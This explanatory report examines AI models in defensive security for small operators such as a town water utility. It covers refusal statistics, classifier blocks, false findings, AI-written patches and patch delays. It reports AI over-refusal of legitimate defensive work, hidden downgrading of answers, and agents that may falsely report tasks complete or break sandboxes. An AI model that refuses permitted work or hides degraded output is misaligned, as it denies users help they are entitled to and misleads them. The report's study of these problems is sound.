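*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) measured how often models refuse requests from people doing legitimate defensive work. It analyzed 2,390 single-question conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. A program searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, such as "I can't help", and sorted the requests by topic and wording.

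| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorization | 11.6% |
| System hardening (tightening a system's settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
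| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 10.2% and Llama at 6.6%.

Most surprisingly, the models refused more often when users explained that they had permission. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote these requests without that claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that the claim may mark a request as sensitive, or that the models have learned to associate it with people trying to trick them.

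They also tested whether particular words caused the refusals by training programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a program that used only attack words and authorization claims scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.827. The models therefore seem to react to a request's overall resemblance to an attack, so avoiding a few words may not help much.

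There are several reasons not to apply these refusal rates directly to small operators. If they did carry over, they would be worrying, because the models most often refused system hardening, the work the example utility needs most.

All three models date from 2024, before the classifiers that Anthropic launched with Fable 5, so the study shows little about today's blocks. The users were trained students under attack, and some of their requests went well beyond what a plant operator would ask. One student, for example, was refused a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. A plant operator is more likely to ask how to change a password, and would use attack vocabulary mainly when pasting in an advisory.

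Some of the groups are also small. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% is so close to the 11.2% for requests without attack vocabulary that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests can have contained such words. By the same arithmetic, the highest rate Campbell and colleagues report, 50% for requests with both attack words and a claim of authorization, comes from about ten requests. They do not give the number of hardening requests, so the 43.8% refusal rate for that group could be 7 out of 16 or 70 out of 160.

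Refusals were also hard to count. Three of the researchers read 200 answers and judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had flagged 50%. The true refusal rates are therefore probably lower than the published ones. How much lower is hard to say, because a random sample of 200 should have contained about 24 flagged answers rather than 100.

The difference between requests with and without attack vocabulary is too large to be chance, even with only 120 requests. Its cause is less certain, because the requests with attack vocabulary may also have asked for riskier things. The rewriting experiment comes closer to isolating the cause, but Campbell and colleagues do not report how often the models would have accepted the original wording on a second try.

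### Complaints about Fable 5, and the changes since

Newer evidence comes mostly from security professionals who tried Fable 5 after its release on June 9, 2026. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force complained that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later listed these tasks as benign.

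At launch, SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's figure that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without any fallback. That is an average over all users, and most people never ask about security, so it doesn't show how often security sessions fell back. If fewer than one session in twenty concerned a sensitive subject, all of those sessions could have fallen back and the figure would still be true.

To end the government's shutdown of the model, Anthropic then made the blocks stricter by adding a classifier that stops, in more than 99% of cases, the technique Amazon's researchers had used. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the company admitted the new classifier would also flag more harmless coding and debugging. Luta Security, which advises on handling vulnerabilities, replied that such coding and debugging is "the daily work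 of defense". In *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review* (O'Connor, 2026), two practitioners described weeks of testing in which even a hint of security sent them to Opus 4.8, as did some questions unrelated to security.

Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards. In September, it said some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5.2, which followed in November, produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 across all subjects in early testing, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones.

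If both reductions applied to the same requests, only about one in six of the original cybersecurity blocks would remain. But they may not overlap fully, since the September figure covered only some users. Neither figure shows how many of the remaining blocks stop honest people, which matters more to a small operator than the total. One clue is that Anthropic charges for some early blocks only in the areas where its classifiers make the fewest mistakes, and as of September these did not include cybersecurity. Anthropic also still warns Fable users on its help page to expect high fallback rates for security questions.

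The complaints are therefore credible for June and July, but probably too harsh for December. They also come from specialists, who ask harder questions than a plant operator would and know what to do when the model refuses. Nobody has published comparable tests with water or school staff.

### A threshold for each kind of output

A model usually cannot tell who is asking, so the developer has to weigh honest and malicious users together. Let *p* be the chance that the person asking is malicious. *B* is the benefit of the answer to an honest person, and *H* is the harm it adds in the hands of a malicious one. The expected benefit of answering is (1 − p)B and the expected harm is pH, so the model should help if

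(1 − p)B > pH

Rearranging this gives p < B/(B + H). When p is below that threshold, answering does more good than harm on average. B and H vary with the kind of output, so the threshold should too.

The next table uses invented numbers for a lay user such as the plant operator, and assumes that 5% of the people asking are malicious.

| Output | B | H | Help if p is below | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Result |
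|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to close off an exposed modem | 10 | 1 | 91% | 9.5 | 0.05 | Help |
| A check that reports whether a flaw is present | 8 | 2 | 80% | 7.6 | 0.1 | Help |
| Working exploit code | 1 | 100 | 1% | 0.95 | 5 | Refuse |

Instructions for closing a modem help the operator a great deal and teach an attacker little. Exploit code is more useful to an attacker than to the operator, who can neither read it nor run it safely. It could even do the operator more harm than good if they tried it on the live pump, in which case the model should refuse to provide it even if all its users are honest.

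A professional tester needs the same code for work. If B were 50 for such a user, the threshold would rise to 33% and the model should help. Verifying customers lowers p, but it does not make exploit code more useful to someone who can't use it. Even if verification brought p down to 1%, the expected harm in the last row would be 1, which still exceeds the expected benefit of 0.99. A verified utility should get fewer refusals when it asks for fixes and checks, but verification is not a reason to give it exploit code.

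H counts only the harm an attacker could not have done anyway. After the Amazon report, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the one exploit in the report. The added harm of that answer was therefore close to zero, so on this rule alone Anthropic had little reason to block it. Anthropic applies similar reasoning when it allows Fable to find flaws that other widely available models can find.

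The best argument for a wide safety margin is that classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a malicious user has a 2% chance of turning an apparent request for a fix into a working exploit. With the numbers above, the average harm rises from 1 to about 3, and the threshold for fixes falls from 91% to 77%, so the model should still help. But if the worst exploits caused harm of 10,000 instead of 100, the average would be about 201 and the threshold would fall just below 5%, so the model should refuse by a small margin.

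Much of the disagreement between Anthropic and its critics is about this number. Researchers see the work they lose each day, while the company is trying to prevent a rare attack that could do far more harm. No one has measured that risk well. For the small operator's most common requests, however, the benefit is high and there is little harmful use to disguise. Instructions for changing a password or moving a controller off the internet don't become an exploit when someone lies to get them, so a developer can set a narrow margin for such answers without settling the larger question.

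### When a test needs an exploit

Defenders also have to test their systems, and testing can require the code the model refuses to write. Katie Moussouris, of Luta Security, told CyberScoop that the most valuable thing a model can do is run "the find, fix, and test loop" of everyday defense. For some flaws, the only conclusive test is to attack the system. An operator who can't do that may spend scarce money on a false finding or trust a patch that doesn't work.

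The operator needs the test result, though, and has no use for the exploit code. A system can write and run the exploit in an isolated environment, then report only whether it worked. Such a report could contain the two facts in the sample result from OpenAI's onboarding guide: the test leaves a harmless marker on the vulnerable version of the software, which confirms the flaw, and the patched version rejects the same input, which confirms the repair. In OpenAI's example the user also keeps the exploit, which a product for small operators would have to withhold.

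Anthropic already accepts applications from companies whose customers use a defensive tool but can't direct the model or see its raw output. This arrangement would suit a plant operator better than verified access to the model itself. Anthropic warns that the classifiers may interrupt exploit validation for unverified users, and even approved users still have some permitted work blocked.

Even if the service returns only a result, an attacker could use it to learn whether somebody else's system is vulnerable, so it should first make the customer prove control of the system, for example by placing a code on it. Old equipment is also hard to test safely, because the utility probably has no spare for a twenty-year-old controller, and running an exploit against the live one might stop the pump.

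This utility can check for many of the weaknesses that matter to it without an exploit. The contractor can find out whether the modem accepts connections from the internet by trying to connect from outside the plant, and the operator can check for a default password by looking at the settings. A model should suggest tests like these first, and suggest an exploit only when no simpler test would answer the question.

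### What a useful refusal contains

OpenAI's onboarding guide also has a sample refusal, in which a user asks for a working exploit for a flaw that lets an attacker run code without signing in. The model declines, then says, "I can build a defensive verifier and document impact, detection, and remediation." A defensive verifier checks for the flaw without providing a way to exploit it.

The offer moves the user from the last row of the table of invented numbers to the rows above it, where the benefit is high and the added harm is low. A security engineer would understand the offer, but a plant operator might not know what a verifier is or why the model wouldn't write the exploit. The offer comes from a sample on a help page, and OpenAI has not published how often its models refuse this helpfully.

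Standard notices from classifiers can be much less useful. In April, Helton asked Claude about new options in Git, a program that tracks changes to code, and received a block notice. The notice said the request appeared to violate Anthropic's policy on cyber content. It linked to the application for verified access and suggested editing the message, starting a new session or trying another model. It did not identify which part of the question triggered the block or offer help with a safer version. Helton, who is familiar with security testing, applied for verification and got it within days.

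A plant operator could easily read the block notice as an accusation and stop asking. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself mean the user broke the rules, and the notice would be a good place to repeat this.

Rephrasing is the usual way around a mistaken refusal. Campbell and colleagues found fewer refusals after the claim of authorization was removed, but a user has to suspect that the claim was the problem. Most people would instead explain further why they deserve help, which in that study was associated with more refusals. Campbell and colleagues also worry that an automated security agent that can't rephrase may fail silently and report its task as complete. A human operator at least notices the refusal, but may not know what to try next.

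For such a user, a refusal should give the reason in ordinary words, a safe next step and the name of a person to contact. At the example utility, it could read: "I can't write code that breaks into this controller, because it would also work on other towns' pumps. You don't need such code to protect your own pump. Check whether the controller has a cellular modem. If it does, call your IT contractor before you unplug the modem, so that you don't lose control of the pump."

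The operator learns from the reason that the subject is allowed and only this particular output is not. The next step should be something a person with no security training can do without harming the plant. The operator needs the contact because the model may have misunderstood the situation, and the operator can't tell whether it has. Anthropic has feedback buttons and an appeal form, but these mainly help the company improve its classifiers, and someone with a stopped pump needs an answer the same day. OpenAI already asks customers to name a reviewer before the first task, and it could show that person's name whenever the model refuses.

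The model can write this kind of refusal more easily than a classifier can, because a classifier only decides whether to stop the exchange. When a classifier blocks a request, the weaker model that takes over could write the explanation. The design is based on what lay users lack, but no one has yet tested it on them. Researchers could test it cheaply by giving plant operators the same blocked task with different refusals and counting how many reach a safe fix.

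Explaining a refusal can help attackers find the model's limits if the explanation reveals which word or file triggered the classifier. The risk is much smaller if the model gives only the type of output it won't provide, since Anthropic already publishes its categories.

### Why silent downgrading is worse

A model's developer can also weaken an answer without telling the user. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it limited the model's usefulness for some requests about developing advanced AI and did not tell the users who made them. These limits never applied to security questions. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, described a huge outcry over the policy. Anthropic apologized and replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to Opus 4.8, which it already used for cybersecurity.

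According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether Fable 5 or a lesser model had answered them, and a plant operator would be even less likely to notice. If a weaker model reviews the utility's device settings and misses the exposed modem, the answer looks like a clean result, and the operator may stop looking. After an outright refusal, the operator at least knows that the settings haven't been checked.

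Visible limits are better for a small operator, even though they would bring more false alarms. Anthropic explained that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust means blocking more harmless requests. But a wrongly blocked request takes up some of the operator's time and perhaps requires a call to the contractor, while a hidden failure can leave the pump exposed for months.

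Visible fallback is often a good outcome for a small operator. Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws as Fable 5 in the Amazon report, and it should easily be able to explain a firewall setting. Small operators should therefore leave automatic switching on, and a contractor who connects the utility's software to the model should configure fallback there too. The notice could be improved by stating whether the answer is complete and, if not, what remains to be checked, since the name "Opus 4.8" means little to a plant operator.

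## Telling true findings from false ones

When the model does answer, the operator has to decide whether to believe it. A finding can mislead someone without security training in at least five ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| How it misleads | Example at the utility | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw does not exist | The model reports a flaw in a controller type the town doesn't own | The contractor spends a day looking for it |
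| The flaw is real, but no attacker can reach it | The flaw is in a web page that the installer switched off | The town replaces a device that was safe |
| The severity is wrong | An old office printer ranks above the open modem at the well | The money goes to the printer |
| The fix fails or breaks something | A firewall rule closes one way into the controller and leaves another open, or cuts off the tank's level sensor | The operator believes the pump is safe, or can no longer see the water level |
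| A clean report looks like proof of safety | The modem is on no list, so the model never checked it | The operator stops looking |

An experienced security engineer would catch many false findings by asking how an attacker would reach the flaw and what would happen next. A plant operator knows what happens if a pump stops, but not how to trace an attacker's route to it.

### Why rare flaws produce many false findings

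Suppose the model checks 1,000 places in the town's systems, such as settings, open connections and software versions, and 10 of them are flawed. If it catches 90% of the flaws and wrongly flags 2% of the 990 sound places, it reports 9 true findings and about 20 false ones. Only about 31% of its findings are true, even though it classified 98% of the sound places correctly.

In general, let *b* be the share of places that are flawed, *s* the share of flaws the model catches, and *f* the share of sound places it wrongly flags. Then

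share of findings that are true = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Adding a validation step that keeps 80% of the true findings and 5% of the false ones would leave about 7 true findings and 1 false one, so about 88% of the remaining findings would be true. But the step would also discard nearly two of the model's findings of real flaws.

The result depends heavily on how many flaws there are to find:

| Flawed places per 1,000 | True findings | False findings | Share true | Share true after validation |
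|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 20 | 4% | 42% |
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 31% | 88% |
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 83% | 99% |

The same model therefore looks less accurate on well-kept systems. If the town fixes most of what the first scan finds, a larger share of the second scan's findings will be false, and the operator may wrongly conclude that the tool has gotten worse.

Assuming that the report lists every flaw is also risky. With 10 flaws, the model misses one and validation discards 1.8 on average, so 2.8 never reach the operator. Any single place not on the list is almost certainly sound, since only about 3 in 1,000 of those places are flawed. But if each flaw has the same independent chance of getting through both steps, the chance that the list contains all 10 is only about 4%.

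### How many findings reviewers confirm

The largest set of real results comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers do. About 50 partners search their own code with Mythos Preview, while Anthropic scans open-source projects. Anthropic sends some of its findings to six outside security firms, which reproduce each problem, reassess its severity and write a report for the project's *maintainers*, the people who look after the software. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate findings by November 2, of which the firms had reviewed 6,376, or about a sixth.

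Some maintainers asked for all of the model's findings, including unreviewed ones. In October, Anthropic created OSS Scanner for them, a free service that scans open-source projects that opt in. Each report includes an explanation, a demonstration of the problem and possible patches. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, reported that Anthropic warned these reports arrive faster but may contain errors.

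Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. His *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes the 45 claimed vulnerabilities that OSS Scanner sent on November 5. An earlier scan of curl with Mythos Preview produced five findings that the model labeled "confirmed", according to Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*.

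| Findings | Judged by | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, rated high or critical by the model, May | Mostly security firms | Real flaw | 90.6% of 1,752 |
| The same findings | Mostly security firms | Real, and high or critical | 62.4% of 1,752 |
| Glasswing, all severities, November | Security firms | Real flaw | 94.2% of 6,376 |
| Mythos Preview scan of Curl, May | Maintainers | Vulnerability | 1 of 5 |
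| OSS Scanner reports on Curl, November | Maintainers | Real problem of any kind | 41 of 45 (91%) |
| The same reports | Maintainers | Vulnerability | 5 of 45 (11%) |

The Curl results from November help reconcile the high and low figures. The model found 41 real problems, but the maintainers considered 36 of them ordinary bugs that an attacker could not realistically exploit. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability. The 11% would have been higher if Curl had not recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. Curl is also one of the most heavily examined programs in the world, so few serious flaws may be left to find.

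Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines true findings broadly, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the affected code is not normally reachable. This definition is reasonable for measuring whether the model understands code, but it is a poor guide to how many findings a town should spend money on.

The model errs most on severity. In the May figures from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than the model had rated them. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Part of this gap arises because Anthropic gives priority to the findings with the highest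 ratings, which will include many of the model's overestimates. But an operator who starts at the top of the list will also select for overestimates.

Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also doubted the rate of true findings, because Anthropic's public ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. This is weak evidence of false findings, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details or learns that somebody else had already reported the flaw. A more serious limit is that the firms did not review a random sample, so the 94.2% may not hold for unchecked candidates. Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that outsiders can't examine the details behind the figures. Anthropic has since published some of these details, but most stay secret while maintainers work on fixes.

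The tool should not show plant operators any of these rates as its accuracy. The rates apply to findings in source code, which a model can read in full and often run. At the utility, the model would work from device settings and network records, some of them out of date, and could not inspect the inner workings of a twenty-year-old controller.

### Why maintainers can use unreviewed reports

Maintainers' main complaint about AI used to be fabricated reports. In his October post *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that these have practically disappeared since spring. Curl now receives many reports that are accurate and hundreds of lines long but unreliable about whether a bug matters for security. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he described them as "Polished, professional, often wrong about security". He wrote in the post that human reporters also struggle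 to judge whether a bug is a security problem.

Such a report is still useful to Curl because its maintainers know the code. As of 2025, the security team had seven long-serving members, and assessing one report took several of them hours to days, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). They can run the demonstration on a spare computer, where a crash does no harm. If they find a flaw, they can fix it in the next release, and everyone who updates will get the fix.

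In one of the November reports, the model had the issue backwards, and its recommended change would have replaced safe code with code that contained the flaw that the report described. Curl's maintainers noticed, but a reader without this knowledge would have seen a detailed warning with a fix attached, much like the other 44.

The work strains even this team. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg announced that reports of low or medium severity must now go to a public page, where volunteers can help assess them. He described the key maintainers as overloaded. After the OSS Scanner reports, he wrote that Curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial.

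In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that each report takes two to eight hours of a maintainer's time. At that rate, the utility's forty findings would take 80 to 320 hours of skilled work.

Limited time also strengthens the case for validation. If the town can pay an outside expert for 40 hours and each finding takes four hours to check, the expert can check only ten of the 29 findings in the invented scan. About three of those ten are true. Validation shortens the list to about eight findings, of which about seven are true, and the expert can check them all in 33 hours. Although validation discards nearly two real flaws, the town learns of more than twice as many real flaws as it would without it.

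Maintainers who opt in to raw reports are making a sensible choice for their position, but a small operator should not get raw reports by default. Anthropic's companion program for critical infrastructure already works through security companies, which can review what the model finds.

### Whether AI-written patches work

Security tools increasingly attach a fix to each finding. Testing such a fix usually means rerunning the original exploit and checking that the program's normal tests still pass. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) explains that a patch can pass all these checks and still leave the flaw open to attack by another route.

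*P2Patch* (2026) measured how often patches that pass their checks can still be bypassed. It attacked the accepted patches for 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs, and the attacks succeeded in 41% of runs. Using the successful attacks to revise the patches improved the repairs but did not make them complete.

The most disputed results come from the password-manager company 1Password. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked the verified-defender versions of ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. They varied the instructions and sometimes gave the models wrong or incomplete information. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved.

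In the results summarized in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), only 26.0% of the patches succeeded, while 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. The paper also cites a later review by the security company Trail of Bits, which pointed out that some prompts had told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbidden them to test their work. By its count, 86% of the patches blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw.

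The two figures measure different things. Blocking one known exploit is the easier standard, and the *P2Patch* results show why it isn't enough. However, results from prompts that demand a wrong fix are weak evidence of how a model performs when it is free to fix the flaw properly, and both companies have since released stronger models. The success rate for an ordinary flaw with a good prompt is probably well above 26%, but an operator shouldn't read 86% as the share of flaws repaired.

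For a lay user, the most dangerous patch is one that keeps the software working but leaves the flaw in place, because nothing looks wrong. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), 10.3% of the patches were of this kind and 24.8% were fully correct. Experts can also find it hard to tell whether a patch is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 patches for ordinary bugs that had passed their tests. Running every test the developers had written showed that 68 were wrong, and comparing each patch's behavior with that of the official fix flagged 260 as suspicious. Reviewers examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51.

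Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging a complex patch often takes as much understanding as writing one. The approval that Claude Security requires therefore adds no protection if it comes from a plant operator who lacks that understanding.

The utility has no code of its own to patch, so its fixes will mostly be changed settings. These studies did not test such fixes, but the lesson about testing still applies. After closing off the modem, the contractor should try every known way in from outside, not just the one in the finding, and the operator should confirm that the pump still responds. For flaws in the product itself, the model should direct the utility to the manufacturer's update rather than write its own patch.

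### How non-experts do with AI help

Microsoft has run the experiments closest to a small operator's situation. The two early ones, now old, tested Security Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's administration and security software.

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 experiment in which 149 novices investigated two simulated attacks. Microsoft required no security expertise and paid them at rates for basic IT skills, so they resemble the town's contractor more than its plant operator. A randomly chosen half had Copilot, and they scored 9.67 out of 15 on the multiple-choice questions, 35% higher than the 7.15 scored by the others. On choosing the right response to the attack, they scored 3.87 out of 5, compared with 2.70. When Microsoft repeated the test with 147 professionals, those without Copilot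 scored 9.07 on the multiple-choice questions, slightly less than the novices who had it.

That is strong evidence that AI can help people with little training. But the novices with Copilot still missed more than a third of the points, and they felt much less inadequate than those without it (32 compared with 52 on a 100-point scale). They thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes, but they finished only about 5 minutes sooner than the others, many of whom had given up. Microsoft also acknowledged that the tasks closely matched what Copilot does well. The program that graded the written summaries counted the key facts in each one but did not check for invented claims, which are the errors a lay user most needs to avoid.

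In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) tested 181 freelancers on the simulated records of a small organization. About half had a year or less of experience in managing devices. On average, those with Copilot scored 6.97 out of 11 and those without it scored 5.18. The Copilot group also reported far more relevant facts in their written answers. The gain was smallest on four multiple-choice questions about how particular settings would affect users and security, which a small operator needs to know before changing a setting on a live system. People with Copilot got 2.01 of these right and people without it got 1.80, a difference that could be due to chance.

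Later studies focused more on professionals. In *Generative AI in Live Operations*, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) found that organizations using Microsoft's AI tools did better on four measures of security and IT work. The researchers could not show that the tools caused the difference, because the organizations that adopted them may have differed in other ways.

### When people trust a wrong answer

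*Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong output, or letting the AI make a decision that a person should have made. To measure it, researchers must deliberately show people some wrong answers. Bono (2025) did this in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* with 167 professional security analysts, who sorted 25 reported emails into malicious and harmless.

One group of analysts saw an AI agent's verdict on each email, with a short justification. The agent had judged every email correctly, so Bono changed some verdicts and attached plausible false reasons. Each analyst's set contained one malicious email that the agent appeared to have cleared and one harmless email that it appeared to have flagged. Analysts who saw the verdicts missed 46% of the wrongly cleared threats, compared with 17% for a control group with no AI.

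The agent's false alarms misled the analysts less than its wrong clean verdicts did. The analysts accepted 54% of the false alarms, but the control group made the same mistake on 48% of those emails, and the difference could be chance. Bono concludes that people add little by rechecking what the agent has cleared, so companies can let it close those cases and have analysts concentrate on the rest. That may suit a large company whose other defenses can catch what the agent misses, but at a utility with one operator, there may be no further check after the agent clears an email.

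The analysts had also been told that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, so agreeing with it was a reasonable bet on any single email. This makes the result harder to dismiss as carelessness, and it suggests that an accuracy figure alone won't make people double-check the agent's verdicts.

Studies from other fields differ on whether novices trust AI too much or too little. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, novices followed the AI more than experienced tutors did. They were right more often overall but more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Written reasoning made people quicker to accept its advice, whether good or bad. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models outperformed novices without them but did worse than the models alone on many tests, apparently partly because they trusted the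 models too little. A small operator could make either mistake, ignoring a true warning about the modem or wrongly trusting a clean report.

Security practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on AI as a greater concern than invented output, because a person can review and discard a false alarm but may never learn of an attack the model missed. The study proposes an experiment comparing junior and senior analysts with and without AI help.

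Everyone tested in these experiments had some way to check the answer. Microsoft's novices had the attack records, and its administrators could look up the settings. Bono's analysts could open each email's files. The plant operator has neither the records nor the training to read them, and a mistake can stop the pump. A trial could apply Bono's method by giving plant operators a scan of a model plant that includes one false finding and omits one real flaw, and recording what they do.

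### What the operator should see

Claude Security labels each finding with a standard weakness category and ratings for confidence and severity, according to SecurityWeek. These labels help a developer sort a long list of findings, but a plant operator would need a different display.

The default list should contain only findings that have passed validation. The tool can keep the rest in a separate file for a qualified reviewer, so that the real flaws among them are not lost. It can also turn some unvalidated findings into questions that the operator can answer. For example, "The well's controller may be exposed to the internet" is hard to act on, but an operator with no security training can answer "Is there a small box with an antenna next to the controller?" by going to the pump house and looking.

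Each finding should begin with its consequence in plain words, because severity labels are the least reliable part of the output and the operator has better information about the plant than the model has. The tool could prompt the operator to describe what would happen if a device stopped for a day, then rank the findings by the answer. The technical reasoning should be one click away for the contractor, because Stenberg's complaints about length apply even more to lay readers, and the tutoring study suggests that a persuasive explanation can make a wrong finding more convincing.

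The display should also state how often findings of the same kind are wrong, as a count rather than a label such as "medium confidence". With the invented numbers above, a validated finding could read: "Someone on the internet could probably stop the pump at the Elm Street well. About one in eight findings like this is wrong. Ask your contractor to try connecting from outside the plant before you change anything."

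A clean result needs the most care, given how Bono's analysts treated one. The tool should never just report "No problems found." A better version would be "No problems found on the 31 devices checked. This scan did not cover cellular modems, the equipment in the pump house, or anything missing from the town's device list." Unlike a percentage, this shows the operator where to look. But the tool can list only the gaps it can infer, so it should always remind the operator to walk through the plant and compare the equipment with the device list.

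The evidence for these defaults is indirect, since neither has been tried on plant operators. Arithmetic and the experience of maintainers support validation, while the evidence for listing what was not checked comes mainly from one trial with professionals. Still, both defaults take little work to build, and a wrong guess about the wording would do far less damage than a list of forty unexplained findings.

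## How long fixes take on old equipment, and what to do until then

Suppose the utility can trust the model's finding that a flaw in the internal software of the well pump's controller lets anyone who can connect to the controller change its program. The model may have taken only minutes to report the flaw, but removing it can take months, and on some equipment it is impossible.

### One fix, step by step

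The waiting times in this table are invented.

| Step | What has to happen | Wait | What can stop it for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's patch | The manufacturer writes and certifies a new version of the controller's software | 60 days | The manufacturer has closed or no longer supports the model |
| Compatibility test | The installer checks that the pump's program and the operator's display work with the new version | 21 days | Nobody has a spare controller or the original programming software |
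| Shutdown window | The operator fills the water tower and picks a day of low demand | 14 days | The town has one well and cannot risk a long stop |
| Contractor visit | The contractor saves a copy of the pump's program, then installs the patch | 14 days | The controller is too old to accept the new version |
| Check | The operator runs the pump, and the contractor confirms that the flaw is gone | 1 day | The pump misbehaves, and the contractor restores the old version |

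The fix takes 110 days, although the hands-on work at the plant might take only one. If AI helped the manufacturer write the patch in half the time, the fix would still take 80 days. Most of the remaining delay comes from the small town's schedule, which a better model would not change.

A twenty-year-old controller may never get a patch. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting it, the model cannot write one either, because the utility does not have the controller's source code. The only complete fix is a new controller, which the town has to pay for out of a future budget. The model should look up the product's support status before it recommends an update, so that it can tell the utility when no patch is coming instead of reminding it to install one.

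### How long organizations take

The best data on *remediation lag* cover flaws that attackers are already using. CISA lists these in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, and Verizon's yearly breach report tracks how quickly organizations fix them. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so its data predate the strongest current models.

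Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that, in that edition, the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43, and organizations fixed only 26% of their KEV flaws. The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records, and Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes them in more detail. Each record is an *instance*, meaning one flaw on one system. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of its instances were still open, compared with 27% a year earlier. About 9% had no prospect of being closed soon.

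Abbasi attributes the slowdown to volume. The number of instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, while the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days. Abbasi concludes that extra staff and tools cannot close the gap and that organizations need automated repair. Qualys sells such automation. Pump controllers are poorly suited to it.

The credit-rating company Moody's found a longer lag. In data from February 2026 on flaws disclosed over the previous two years, the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws known to be exploited and 107 days for others, according to Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*.

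| Data | Who was sampled | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, via Tenable | Organizations in Verizon's breach report | Median time to patch KEV flaws | 43 days |
| Qualys, via Abbasi | Organizations with Qualys records | Median time from detection to closure, per instance | 9 days |
| Same | Same | Instances open 28 days after CISA's listing | 35% |
| Moody's, via Poireault | Organizations tracked by the ratings company Bitsight | Median time to patch exploited flaws | 87 days |

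These figures differ partly because they are measured from different starting points and to different end points. Qualys's nine-day figure counts from when an organization discovers a flaw, so a flaw found on Monday and fixed on Friday has a lag of four days, even if it became public last year. The end point matters too, because an organization with a thousand laptops may patch most of them in a week and then take two months to reach the last one.

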